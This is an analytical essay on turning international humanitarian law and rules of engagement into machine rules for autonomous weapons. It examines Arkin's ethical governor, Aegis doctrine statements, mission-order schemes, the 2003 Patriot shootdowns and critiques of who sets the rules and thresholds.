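# Turning Human Ethical Judgement into Rules for Autonomous Weapons, and Whose Judgement Is Encoded

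## What has to be translated, and who takes part

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and engages (applies force to) targets without further human action. Anyone who uses such a weapon in war must obey international humanitarian law (IHL), the law governing conduct in armed conflict, and usually stricter orders from superiors. Diplomats, lawyers and officers wrote these norms for human readers, using words such as "excessive" and "feasible". A computer cannot apply such words until someone supplies a category to recognise, a condition to test or numbers to compare. Formalisation is the work of restating a norm in logic, numbers or code so that a machine can apply it.

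### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes IHL, defines these weapons in much the same way. According to its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), sensors measure things like heat, shape, speed or radar reflection, and the weapon strikes when the readings match a stored "target profile", such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. The user therefore knows what kind of thing the weapon will strike, but usually not which one, or exactly where or when. Much of what follows is about who writes the target profile and what they put into it.

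By this definition, autonomous weapons are old. They include landmines and the close-in guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship. A mine's pressure plate even implements a crude formal rule, because it sets off the mine when the weight on it passes a certain threshold.

Others define "autonomous weapon" much more narrowly. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, contrast a "standard" view, which the ICRC and the United States Department of Defense share, with "demanding" views that require something closer to agency. Britain's defence ministry once reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to state that it had no fully autonomous weapons and no plans for any. Lundgren and Wood object that a definition should not settle in advance whether such weapons exist or are lawful. They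 also find the standard view too broad, because it covers both a landmine and a missile-armed drone, and they keep it only as a base for more specific terms. This breadth matters little for studying formalisation, because both devices contain somebody's rule about what to strike.

States discuss autonomous weapons in a Group of Governmental Experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that works by consensus, and diplomats there have argued over single words. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, published by Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks, lists the verb "identify" among the most debated issues of a week of talks in 2025. Some feared that adding it to "select and engage" would narrow the class of weapons covered. In September 2026 the experts agreed on a working characterisation that includes the verb. According to a United Nations transcript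 of the session, the chair explained that the characterisation depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. He said that personnel who have picked out a particular enemy formation have chosen the targets, but that a weapon falls within the characterisation if they have named only a class of targets and the system determines which objects in that class to engage.

What autonomous weapons can do in 2026 depends partly on how they are defined. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, an explainer from early 2026, describes the Bumblebee, a drone in use in Ukraine. A person selects the target, and the drone can carry out the rest of the attack alone, including the final strike. Transformer concluded that no weapon then in use was fully autonomous. The ICRC would not count the Bumblebee as an autonomous weapon when used this way either, because locking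 on to a target that a person has chosen is not selection, but it does count the ship's gun. Activists cited by the Associated Press in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) say that drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few conflicts but are not widely deployed. According to the ICRC, most autonomous weapons in service attack missiles, radars and warships in places without civilians, and a human supervisor can nearly always intervene. The ICRC also sees militaries loosening those limits, and ethical judgement becomes much harder to translate into rules when they do.

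### The norms that go in

Three legal duties and one kind of military order make up most of the material.

Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants and military objectives, never civilians as such. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying it, in the circumstances at the time, offers a definite military advantage. A tank meets that test by its nature. A bus may meet it only while it carries soldiers, though it looks the same before and after. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and returns to civilian use before the strike.

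Proportionality bans attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage anticipated. Suppose one sniper is firing from the roof of an apartment block full of families, and the only available weapon would bring down the building. The sniper is a lawful target, but an attack that kills dozens of residents to stop him would very probably be excessive. Both the expected harm and the military advantage can change, since residents may leave or return, and stopping the sniper matters more if he is holding up a battalion. States also disagree about the scope of the comparison. Some weigh the advantage of an attack as a whole rather than judging each strike in isolation.

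Precautions in attack are the steps a party must take to spare civilians even when the target is lawful. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026), a handbook from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, gives the customary formula, which requires constant care and "all feasible precautions" to avoid or at least minimise incidental harm. For example, a commander who can destroy an arms factory equally well at noon or at night should attack at night, when the workers are at home.

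Rules of engagement (ROE) are orders from a military authority stating when and how its forces may use force. They can be stricter than the law, and a headquarters can change them far faster than states can change a treaty. The law might allow a helicopter crew to hit an ammunition truck on a village road, while the crew's ROE forbid any strike within 500 metres of houses unless a general approves it. An order like that is already partly in a form that can be coded, because it contains a distance, a condition and an exception, but somebody still has to decide what counts as a house.

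### The commander inside the law

The treaty text on proportionality gives no formula for weighing a radar against a human life, so someone has to judge what is excessive. Lawyers usually assess that judgement by asking what an imagined "reasonable military commander" could have concluded from the information available at the time, without hindsight.

A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the UN war crimes tribunal used this standard in its 2000 report. But the committee thought it unlikely that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would give the same relative weight to military advantage and civilian injury. It also expected commanders from different military traditions, with different amounts of combat experience, to disagree in close cases.

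So part of the law's content is missing from its text, and a person supplies it case by case. The drafters addressed the duty to take precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack" and likewise left them to work out what is feasible. The law still settles some cases, since no reasonable commander would flatten an inhabited building to kill one sniper, and a programmer could forbid many attacks like that. In less clear cases, the programmer has no formula to copy and can only consult or imitate a reasonable commander, and the standard does not specify which army that commander served in or what he or she had lived through.

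### One sentence of law, made ready for a machine

Distinction looks like the easiest of these duties to formalise, because it seems to involve sorting and no weighing. IHL protects civilians from attack "unless and for such time as they directly participate in hostilities". A first attempt in logic is short:

$$\text{Civilian}(x) \wedge \neg\,\text{Participating}(x,t) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{do not attack } x \text{ at time } t$$

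This is fine as logic but nearly useless as an instruction to a weapon, because none of its terms corresponds to anything a sensor measures.

The translator must first define the terms. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian stealing weapons from a military base. If he means to sell them for his own profit, he is not participating in hostilities and remains protected. If he is taking them to help the enemy, he is a lawful target while he does it. His movements may be the same in both cases, and only his intention differs. The translator must also define "for such time as", by deciding whether participation starts when a man collects a rocket, sets out with it or fires it.

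Someone must then specify what evidence stands in for the defined terms, such as a long object, a posture or a direction of travel that a camera might register. These proxies fail in predictable cases. The ICRC points out that a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender and a soldier about to shoulder one can produce similar readings. Objects cause the same problem. Persi Paoli and colleagues list among their adverse conditions a convoy whose military cargo trucks resemble commercial freight vehicles.

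Since the evidence is never conclusive, the rule also needs a threshold, a number at which it starts or stops applying. Write $e$ for the sensor evidence and $\theta$ for the certainty required, and the exception for participating civilians becomes

$$\text{treat } x \text{ as participating only if } \Pr(\text{Participating}(x,t) \mid e) \geq \theta$$

Suppose the software's probabilities are accurate, so that of every hundred people it scores at 0.95, ninety-five are participating. With $\theta$ at 0.95, a strike on someone who just meets the threshold has one chance in twenty of hitting a protected civilian. Raising $\theta$ to 0.99 cuts that to one in a hundred, but it also lets more real attackers go, some of whom will kill people. The law does not contain either figure. Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that sets out most of these rules, presumes civilian status in case of doubt,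 and the ICRC asks for "sufficient indicators to warrant an attack", but someone still has to choose how much doubt is too much.

The last things to translate are exceptions, which can have exceptions of their own. A combatant who is wounded, unconscious or surrendering is *hors de combat* (out of the fight), and nobody may attack him. But countries don't agree on a single sign of surrender. According to the ICRC, France and Belgium treat a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a wish to negotiate. Whoever writes the rule for white flags has to choose one of these meanings or find a way to leave the question open.

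The ICRC holds that an attack with an autonomous weapon begins when the weapon is activated, though not everyone agrees. On this view, the user must be satisfied before activation that every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is running, would be lawful. The ICRC therefore prefers targets whose status does not change. The sonar signature of an enemy submarine is a fairly good proxy for "military objective", but the outline of a utility truck is a poor one because fleeing families drive the same model.

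The ICRC concludes that judgements about the status of persons "cannot be reduced to mathematical formulae". Elsewhere it says, less strongly, that the definitions of combatant and military objective "resist being entirely reduced" to one. The weaker wording allows for partial translation, and the submarine example suggests that for some targets a partial translation may capture much of the judgement required.

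### The people along the way

Many people work on a norm before it reaches the weapon. Treaty drafters choose the wording, often leaving it vague enough for everyone to sign, and states then interpret it differently. Persi Paoli and colleagues report that many of the disagreements about autonomous weapons are old disagreements about IHL that the new weapons amplify. States are also not all bound by the same treaties. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, told the expert group in September 2026 that the "must" clauses in the group's report apply to each state only to the extent of its own obligations.

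Military lawyers turn a state's reading of the law into manuals, advice on rules of engagement and legal reviews of new weapons. Procurement officials write requirements into contracts. A notice from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, on the UNODA page for the expert group's 2026 meetings, describes procurement as the phase in which buyers specify how human and machine will interact. Engineers choose the sensors and write the software. Where the software learns from examples, other workers label them, deciding, for instance, whether a blurred vehicle in a photograph is a troop carrier or a removal van. Testers decide which situations the weapon must be tested in and which responses count as passing. Finally, commanders set the terms of each use. In the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft from the same expert group, states provisionally agreed that these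 terms should include limits on the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.

These people perform three roles, which discussions of the subject often confuse. The author of a norm decides what people may and may not do. States are authors when they make treaties, and a headquarters is one when it issues ROE. The translator decides which terms, evidence and exceptions represent that norm in the machine. The setter of numbers chooses the thresholds and limits, such as 0.95, 500 metres or six hours.

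One person can hold more than one role, sometimes without noticing. An engineer who leaves a classifier's cut-off at its default value has set a number that no lawyer or commander discussed, and a labeller who files every pickup truck with a mounted pole under "armed vehicle" has done part of the translation. Even an explicit rule-checker, such as the roboticist Ronald Arkin's ethical governor, a software component that can block a proposed lethal action, needs someone to write its constraints and someone to choose its thresholds. Keeping the roles apart also helps clarify disputes between AI companies and governments over military contracts, where "setting the limits" can refer to any of the three.

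Three questions follow. The first is who should specify the norms and the numbers, since states, armed forces, companies and the civilians at risk all have some claim to do so but want different things. The second is whether people who have never fought can faithfully encode a judgement that the law assigns to a military commander, when even experienced commanders disagree in close cases. The third is which parts of a norm survive formalisation, and the answer may well differ between the submarine and the man carrying weapons out of the base.

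## Prohibitions written as logic, by engineers and by commanders

In 2006 Ronald Arkin, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed to the US Army Research Office that he develop software to hold armed robots to the laws of war, and the Army paid for the work. By 2009 he and his colleagues had a working prototype, which they called the ethical governor after the device James Watt used to keep a steam engine's speed within safe bounds. The prototype ran only in simulation, and Communications of the ACM reported that it was unclear when, if ever, the Defense Department would use the system. But Arkin's team published the rule format, the algorithm and some test cases, so outsiders can trace a sentence of law into a program, which they can rarely do with a real weapon.

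The governor either lets through to the weapon or blocks each action proposed by another part of the robot's software, the behavioural controller. In the demonstrations the controller proposed attacking every enemy it recognised, so all the restraint had to come from the governor. Park's *Ronald C. Arkin* summarises Arkin's book on the project, which adds three components. One limits which actions the robot can generate, one adjusts its constraints after it has acted, and one helps assign responsibility to a human when something goes wrong.

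### What a stored rule contains

The governor stores each norm as a constraint, a short record with several fields. The example that Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, give concerns cultural property:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition |
| Origin | Laws of war |
| Brief description | Cultural Proximity Prohibition |
| Full description | A ban on attacking cultural property, including buildings dedicated to religion, art and science |
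| Activity | Active |
| Logical form | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark |

"Discriminated" here means recognised, with enough certainty, as an enemy.

Only three of these fields affect what the robot does. The type sets whether the rule forbids or requires firing, the activity flag switches the rule on or off, and the logical form gives the conditions under which it applies. The other fields let an operator find out why the weapon didn't fire. The program never compares the formula with the sentence of law stored beside it, and in this example they don't match, because the sentence protects buildings from attack while the formula protects enemy soldiers standing near one.

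The governor stores its constraints in two databases. Long-term memory holds those that encode the laws of war, and changing them requires what the designers call two-key permission, presumably so that no one person can rewrite them between missions. Short-term memory holds the rules of engagement (ROE) for a single operation. This split suits the different speeds at which treaties and orders change, but someone has to decide which memory each rule belongs in. An operator can also override a constraint through its activity flag, so two-key permission protects the laws of war only if it also covers changes to that flag.

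The prototype used propositional logic, in which each term is simply true or false and terms combine through words like AND and NOT. Deontic logic is richer, with special operators for "obligatory" and "permitted". Arkin and colleagues thought that first-order logic, which adds variables and words like "every", would be enough for war, because the law and the ROE set out fairly clearly what they require and forbid. The human rights lawyer Sarah Knuckey, whose comments Park includes, suggested that lawyers might find this view overly optimistic after a decade of heated argument about what "distinction" and "direct participation in hostilities" mean. The choice of logic probably matters less than that disagreement, because someone would still have to define the terms of a more expressive logic.

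### From a proposed shot to a verdict

The robot's perception software labels each possible target with a class $p$, such as "combatant", and a certainty $\lambda$. Someone sets a threshold $\tau$ for each class before the operation begins. This threshold works like the certainty threshold in the rule about participating civilians. If $\lambda$ is below $\tau$, the robot may not fire, but it can move to get a better look.

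Then the governor works through its checks in a fixed order. Write $F_1, \dots, F_n$ for the logical forms of the active prohibitions, $O_1, \dots, O_m$ for those of the active obligations, and $P$ for the result of the proportionality check. The robot may fire only if

$$\lambda \geq \tau \;\wedge\; (\neg F_1 \wedge \dots \wedge \neg F_n) \;\wedge\; (O_1 \vee \dots \vee O_m) \;\wedge\; P$$

The procedure runs only while a person has authorised lethal force, military necessity exists and somebody has accepted responsibility. If a target has surrendered or been wounded since the robot identified him, the program reclassifies him as a noncombatant and sends friendly forces a request to take him prisoner. The program relies on the perception software to recognise the surrender.

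The order gives prohibitions priority. If any prohibition is true, the robot does not attack, whatever the obligations require. Otherwise, one true obligation is enough to move on to proportionality. The robot never fires if it has no obligations loaded, but if it has no prohibitions loaded, nothing at that step stops it.

The middle check is odd compared with ordinary military orders. ROE mostly specify when soldiers *may* fire, but the governor needs a rule that the robot *must*, such as "enemy convoys must be engaged". To get any use out of the robot, somebody has to turn permissions into duties, even though requiring more than permission for a shot looks cautious. A human soldier can let a lawful target go for reasons nobody wrote down, but the robot can do so only if a prohibition or the proportionality check happens to cover the case.

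Proportionality is checked last, mostly against a small table of acceptable damage. The 2009 pseudocode went straight from optimising the attack to engaging the target, even though the procedure it called could fail to find an acceptable weapon. The version Arkin and colleagues published later adds an explicit branch for not engaging when proportionality can't be achieved.

All of this assumes that the robot can distinguish targets accurately. Arkin and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and admit that such discrimination was beyond the state of the art in most situations when they wrote. They expected machines to outperform humans eventually, through faster processing, more sensors and data from many viewpoints. Machine perception has improved a great deal since then, but the governor's published rules also contain terms that sensor data could not settle even in principle, and better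 perception does not help with those.

After the robot fires, a component called the ethical adaptor compares the damage the robot predicted with the damage that the robot or troops on the ground observe, and adds to a running total. The designers call this total guilt, though they explain in a footnote that the robot doesn't feel any. As the total rises, the adaptor disables weapons, starting with the most destructive. When the total reaches a set maximum, a last prohibition forbids all lethal action until people have reviewed the mission, unless an operator overrides the prohibition and takes responsibility for doing so.

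In one simulated mission, with the maximum set at 100, the robot drops a guided bomb expecting no harm to civilians. Two die and a building suffers heavy damage. The adaptor computes

$$0.75 \times (2 \times 1 + 1 \times 50 + 1 \times 25) = 57.75$$

The two deaths contribute 2 inside the bracket, exceeding the permitted number of civilian casualties contributes 50, and excess damage to the building contributes 25. The factor of 0.75 reflects the mission's importance, and a more important mission would produce less guilt. A friendly casualty has infinite weight, so a single one would disarm the robot immediately. Arkin and colleagues chose these numbers arbitrarily, as placeholders to prove the concept. Somebody would have to choose the real ones, and an army would probably also favour its own soldiers.

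### The cemetery

The best-known test case shows how much can depend on a single term. An unmanned aircraft flies a fixed route with orders to attack groups of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks, but only inside two "kill zones". In the first zone it finds enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery. The controller proposes to attack them.

The governor's evidence generator turns the sensor readings and map data into statements: the target is inside the kill zone, it is discriminated, it is a gathering of troops, and it is close to a cultural landmark. The program then tests the prohibitions. The one against attacking outside the mission boundaries is false. For the cultural rule, both terms are true:

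$$\underbrace{\text{TargetDiscriminated}}_{\text{true}} \;\wedge\; \underbrace{\text{TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark}}_{\text{true}} \;=\; \text{true}$$

The governor blocks the attack because one true prohibition is enough to forbid it. It does not check the obligations or proportionality. It reports which constraint was responsible, so the human commander learns why the aircraft did not fire.

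The first term has no effect here, because the algorithm has already rejected any target that isn't discriminated. The result depends entirely on the second term, which reflects two decisions.

One is the meaning of "proximity", for which the law gives no distance. Someone must choose the distance, and it is set in the evidence generator, outside the constraint itself. If an engineer changed it from 200 metres to 20, the record in long-term memory, including its two keys, would look the same, but soldiers 100 metres from the graves would lose their protection. In the roles described earlier, the engineer who picks the distance is a setter of numbers, even though the constraint looks like a legal rule.

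Arkin's team made the other decision, that a cemetery is a cultural landmark, when they labelled it as one in the simulated mission area. In a real operation the label would come from whoever prepared the map, who might be a lawyer, an intelligence analyst or a contractor with a list of place names. If a burial ground is missing from the map, the system gets no statement about a landmark, so this rule has no effect.

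Arkin and colleagues say they modelled the scenario loosely on a real event. In 2006 American forces in Afghanistan photographed a large group of suspected Taliban fighters at a funeral and did not bomb them, because they were in a cemetery. Press reports at the time attributed this to rules of engagement. If that's right, the restraint was an order stricter than the law, and it should have gone into the governor's short-term memory, where a commander can change it for the next mission. The published constraint instead lists the laws of war as its origin. In the simulation the governor withheld fire, as the human commanders had, before checking for civilians. A military lawyer could object that combatants remain lawful targets at a funeral and that the serious question was whether civilians were among the mourners.

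### The coded rules beside the treaties

The wording of the cultural rule closely follows Article 27 of the 1907 Hague Regulations, a treaty on land warfare, which lists buildings dedicated to religion, art, science or charitable purposes, historic monuments, and hospitals. But Article 27 requires attackers to spare them only "as far as possible" and "provided they are not being used at the time for military purposes". The cultural rule leaves out both qualifications. Article 27 also concerns buildings and monuments, and a cemetery may contain neither.

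Later treaties define the category more narrowly and handle exceptions differently. The 1954 Hague Convention covers property "of great importance to the cultural heritage of every people". Some cemeteries would qualify, but an ordinary village graveyard probably wouldn't. States that joined the convention may waive the protection only where military necessity "imperatively" requires it. A 1999 protocol tightened this exception for the states that accepted it. The property must have become a military objective through its function, there must be no feasible alternative, and an officer commanding at least a battalion must normally make the decision. Attackers must also give an effective warning when circumstances permit.

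The governor's hospital rule takes its description almost word for word from Article 18 of the Fourth Geneva Convention, under which civilian hospitals may "in no circumstances" be the object of attack. But under Article 19, a hospital can lose its protection if somebody uses it, outside its humanitarian duties, for acts harmful to the enemy. It loses protection only after the attacker has given a warning, with a reasonable time limit "in all appropriate cases", and the warning has gone unheeded. Neither treating wounded soldiers nor storing the small arms taken from them counts as a harmful act.

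One could write most of this in logic:

$$\text{Hospital}(x) \wedge \neg\big(\text{HarmfulUse}(x) \wedge \text{Warned}(x) \wedge \text{Unheeded}(x)\big) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{do not attack } x$$

The rule's logical structure is easy to code, but some of its terms are harder than others. An officer can tell the machine that a warning has been given, so that term needs no sensor. "Harmful use" is much harder, because a camera would have to distinguish a rifle confiscated from a patient from a rifle in use at a window. "Unheeded" needs a deadline, and someone has to judge how long is reasonable for evacuating a ward of people on ventilators. The 1999 protocol offers a way around some of these difficulties, because its exception for cultural property already requires a decision by a specified kind of officer. A coded version could wait for that officer's approval and leave the judgement to them.

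Leaving the exceptions out makes the governor stricter than the law, which is safer for patients and monuments and defensible in a prototype. But it endangers soldiers who come under fire from a protected building and the civilians they are defending, and an enemy who learned the rule could place mortars in churchyards. The two rules also treat "proximity" differently. In the team's other published scenario, a convoy is close to a hospital, but this rules out only the weapon positions from which the blast would reach the building, not the attack itself.

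Nallur's survey of attempts to program ethics into machines, *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), identified the general difficulty. The designer of a rule-based system has to decide in advance which rules to include, and the machine then copes badly with anything the designer didn't anticipate. Adding the missing exceptions for hospitals would help in those cases, but the designer still wouldn't know which other exceptions were missing.

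### Rules that a ship's officers write

Armed forces had been writing machine-readable engagement rules for decades before Arkin started. The US Navy's Aegis system, in service since 1983, links a warship's radar, computers and missiles. Officers control its automation through "doctrine statements", which are if-then rules about the objects the radar is tracking. An invented example is "If an unidentified object is approaching faster than a given speed, below a given altitude and inside a given range, and does not answer a friendly identification signal, then treat it as hostile." The resulting action can range from labelling the object on a screen to launching a missile.

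Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, describes the Aegis crew's options in his book *Army of None* (2018). In some modes the crew decides on each shot. In the most automatic mode, called Auto-Special, Aegis fires at anything that meets the active statement's conditions unless someone stops it. The crew can prepare sets of statements for different situations and switch them on and off as needed, and a separate switch prevents all firing.

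In the governor's terms, a doctrine statement that fires a missile is an obligation, and its prohibitions are implicit in its conditions. No term in the example means "civilian". An airliner is safe only because somebody chose the numbers with airliners in mind, and airliners normally fly too high and too slowly to match them. This works much better over open sea than it would over a city, where targets and civilians move at the same speeds.

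Aegis has the advantage that the officers who prepare its statements serve on or near the ship. They know which air routes cross the area and which missiles the other side owns, and they will be present when the rule runs. An officer who can switch a statement off is also more likely to remember what is in it. But the Navy does not publish its operational settings, because an enemy could plan flights to avoid them. The fielded system is therefore much harder for outsiders to examine than the one that was only run in simulation.

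### Mission orders with constraints

Don Brutzman and his colleagues at the Naval Postgraduate School, a university for military officers in California, have tried to extend this way of working to robots that operate out of contact. Brutzman, Blais, Davis and McGhee describe the design in *Ethical Mission Definition and Execution for Maritime Robots Under Human Supervision* (2018). They argue that people can use a robot ethically without giving it artificial moral reasoning, because robots can work from clear orders and limits as human crews do.

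A mission in their scheme is a set of goals. In one example, an underwater vehicle searches an area, takes a water sample, searches a second area, meets another vehicle and goes to a recovery point. Each goal can end in success, failure or an exception, such as a conflict with a constraint, and the order specifies the next goal for each outcome. Constraints limit what the robot may do while pursuing its goals. An order might forbid it to enter a neighbouring country's waters or require a person's confirmation before any use of force.

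Since each goal has only three possible endings, people can trace every path through the mission before launch. A mission without loops and at most five goals long has no more than $3^5 = 243$ sequences of outcomes, which a computer can list instantly and an officer could read in an afternoon. The team also describes the parts of a mission in a formal vocabulary, called an ontology, so that software can look for contradictions. If one paragraph sends the vehicle through a strait that another puts off limits, the checker should find the conflict while someone can still fix it.

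This scheme seems to avoid the governor's worst ambiguity about authorship, because the commander who signs the order is the author of its constraints. But the commander still depends on whoever built the vocabulary, and can forbid only what it can express. An order can also be consistent and still be wrong. A mission to sink every fishing boat in a bay could pass a check for contradictions unless someone had also loaded a rule about civilian vessels. The group has developed the scheme through simulated missions, and it remains a research design.

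### Orders as legal instruments

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) goes further and proposes giving the code legal force. Its Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA) is mostly for commercial AI agents, but one chapter covers defence. An armed force would enter each autonomous system in a register that ties it to a responsible legal person and an accountable officer. It would then attach "smart legal instruments", which pair ordinary legal text with executable rules. A component called the legal interlock would check each action against these instruments before the system acted, then allow it, deny it or refer it to a named commander.

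The mission plan is the main instrument. A planner drafts it in the usual format for military orders and adds a rule to the relevant paragraphs, stating the condition under which an act is permitted or forbidden and any notice the system must send. The officer's ordinary approval of the plan also serves as a cryptographic signature, and the register records that officer as the person who set its scope. For chosen classes of attack, the plan can require several officers to approve separately through their own interlocks. These interlocks would control the use of force itself, unlike Arkin's two keys, which controlled changes to the rules.

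Blycha and colleagues illustrate the idea with a fictional exercise in which a search-and-rescue drone is likely to lose its radio link while flying through mountains. Four rules run on a chip in the drone and block any manoeuvre that would break them, whether or not the link works. Two more run at headquarters, which applies them to the drone's records after contact returns. If the drone stays out of contact, its authority lapses at limits fixed in the plan. Blycha and colleagues leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper, so AULA is only a proposal for battlefield judgement.

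It would help establish some facts after a strike, such as who approved the rules and which version was running. But the governor's constraints also paired text with code, and a signature does not make the two agree. The plan to run "commander's intent" this way is harder to accept. Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose, meant to guide subordinates when the plan has failed. Blycha and colleagues claim that their method would apply the commander's judgement to each engagement at machine speed. It would apply only the part of that judgement the commander had written down beforehand, and intent matters most in situations that nobody described in advance.

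### Patriot in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. These incidents give some idea of what happens when a weapon is used in a situation its settings were not designed for.

On 23 March a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. Its identification equipment was apparently not working. The Patriot's computer compared the aircraft's flight path with stored criteria and classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew had about a minute to react and lacked communications equipment that would have given them more information about the airspace. They fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed, and killed both airmen.

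The British board of inquiry listed the classification criteria among the contributing factors. The software had applied them as written, but they were generic, designed to cover anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and the board thought they should have reflected the threat from Iraq. The board also criticised the rules of engagement for these missiles and found that crews had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The crew had broadly followed their Army training.

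On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. This time the system had reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist. By Scharre's account, a headquarters told the battery to bring its launchers to ready, and because the battery's computer was in an automatic firing mode, that was enough to launch. The people involved had thought of "ready" as a step before the decision to fire.

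A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, reported in 2005 that Patriot was largely automatic, a design suited to heavy missile attacks. In the war it reviewed, Iraq made nine ballistic missile attacks while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. Suppose, hypothetically, that the classification rule catches every missile and mistakes one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile. Over 41,000 sorties it would produce about four false alarms and nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be friendly aircraft. In a war with 100 missiles and 1,000 sorties, the same rule would probably produce no false alarms. An error rate that is tolerable in the heavy missile attacks the designers expected can therefore be far too dangerous when missiles are few and friendly aircraft are many.

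The Tornado case favours having rules written locally. An officer writing settings for Iraq in 2003 could have left out missiles that Iraq did not have, just as an Aegis crew can adjust its doctrine for a particular sea. But that would not have prevented the error with the false ballistic missile, because no prohibition helps if the evidence it relies on is wrong. The governor would have had the same problem with a target misidentified with high certainty. AULA's interlock might have refused unverified data, but if the sensor record had passed its checks, it would have allowed the shot and logged it. The panel recommended giving operators more involvement and control, which meant changing the training and displays as well as the software.

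### Matthias's objections to the governor

The philosopher Andreas Matthias, who spent over a decade as a software developer, thinks the problem begins with who controls the rules. In *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, Matthias (2011) called Arkin's ethical governor misleading and dangerous. He objects to the name because it suggests a likeness to Watt's governor for steam engines. The owner of a steam engine wants it to run at a safe speed, so Watt's governor never works against the owner's interests. An army using an ethical governor also wants to win, and will sometimes do better if the governor fails to stop something. Matthias concludes that this conflict of interest makes effective control impossible in the form Arkin proposed.

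"Impossible" seems too strong. Armies sometimes punish their own soldiers for war crimes, and they have reasons to obey the law, including discipline and the hope that the enemy will obey it too. Arkin's design also separates the law from mission orders and puts it behind two keys. But both keys would presumably belong to the same army, so Matthias is right that the design provides no check from outside that army.

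In *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden*, an interview with Reisener and Lehr (2012), Matthias criticised the rules of engagement (ROE) that Arkin wanted to encode. Arkin's book quotes rules from the Kosovo conflict. One protects civilians and civilian objects from attack. Another, as Matthias quotes it, makes an enemy aircraft flying in enemy territory a legitimate target. Matthias reads the second rule as covering civil airliners, which contradicts the first, and he concludes that ROE can't serve as binding instructions.

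This objection is weaker than it looks. The governor tests prohibitions first, so it would not fire on an airliner it recognised as civilian, even if an obligation to fire also applied. A checker like Brutzman's might find the conflict before the mission. A military lawyer would probably say that "enemy aircraft" always meant military aircraft, but that answer supports Matthias, because the lawyer is supplying a word that the rule left out. If the software could not tell that the aircraft was civilian, the prohibition would not apply and the software would follow the badly drafted rule.

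He has a stronger case on secrecy. Reisener and Lehr record him asking who has read the code, who has approved it and whether the enemy may inspect it, since the enemy has an interest in being treated decently. He describes the people who draft ROE as a secret circle that voters cannot identify or hold to account. He wants independent outsiders to build any moral software and the whole programme to be open to the public. Arkin's team did publish its algorithm. But the more useful a rule is in combat, the stronger the reason to hide it, as with the settings on an Aegis ship. An armed force could publish its legal constraints and keep its distances and thresholds secret, but in the cemetery case the distance decided who was protected.

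Matthias also points out that the Army paid for Arkin's research, and says Arkin's reported success is therefore no surprise. The funding is a reason to check the claims carefully, but it doesn't show that they are false. The published claims are fairly modest. Arkin and colleagues describe the whole field as in its infancy and their numbers as arbitrary.

*Algorithmic moral control of war robots* makes two more philosophical charges, that the governor's design equates law and ROE with morality and that it leaves no place for conscience and dissent. Arkin answers the first partly by defining his terms. He told Robohub that an ethical robot is one that can comply with human ethical and social norms, in some cases as set out in international or national law. On that view the governor doesn't need a theory of morality, because people have already made the moral judgements and written them down.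 Arkin and colleagues even contend that a robot that strictly obeys the laws of war thereby exhibits compassion, because the drafters built compassion into the law. That is a stretch, but it is reasonable to claim that a robot could comply with some laws without understanding why they exist. Whether all of morality can be put into rules is a separate question.

The objection about dissent is harder to answer. Matthias reminded Reisener and Lehr that some Germans saved lives by refusing orders under the Nazis, and that some soldiers in the Arab Spring would not fire on their fellow citizens. Robots in their place would have obeyed. Arkin, as Park explains, worries instead about soldiers who commit atrocities out of anger or stress, and he hypothesises that robots could behave better. Matthias replied that shops don't ban human customers just because some of them steal.

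Both are right about the soldiers they describe, and nobody has data on how the two effects would balance. A governor can refuse an order, which Matthias's killer robots could not do. If the hospital rule is active and the hospital is on the map, the weapon will not fire, even if an angry officer orders it to. But it can refuse only on grounds that somebody wrote in advance, and a government that wanted to fire on its own citizens would control the people who hold the keys.

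## Proportionality turned into numbers

Proportionality, the ethical governor's last check, is a matter of degree, whereas each of the governor's prohibitions is either true or false. Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I bans an attack if the civilian deaths, injuries and damage that the attacker should expect "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, who edited the ICRC's study of customary law, find that the same rule is customary law in all armed conflicts. It therefore covers states that never joined the treaty, such as the United States and Israel.

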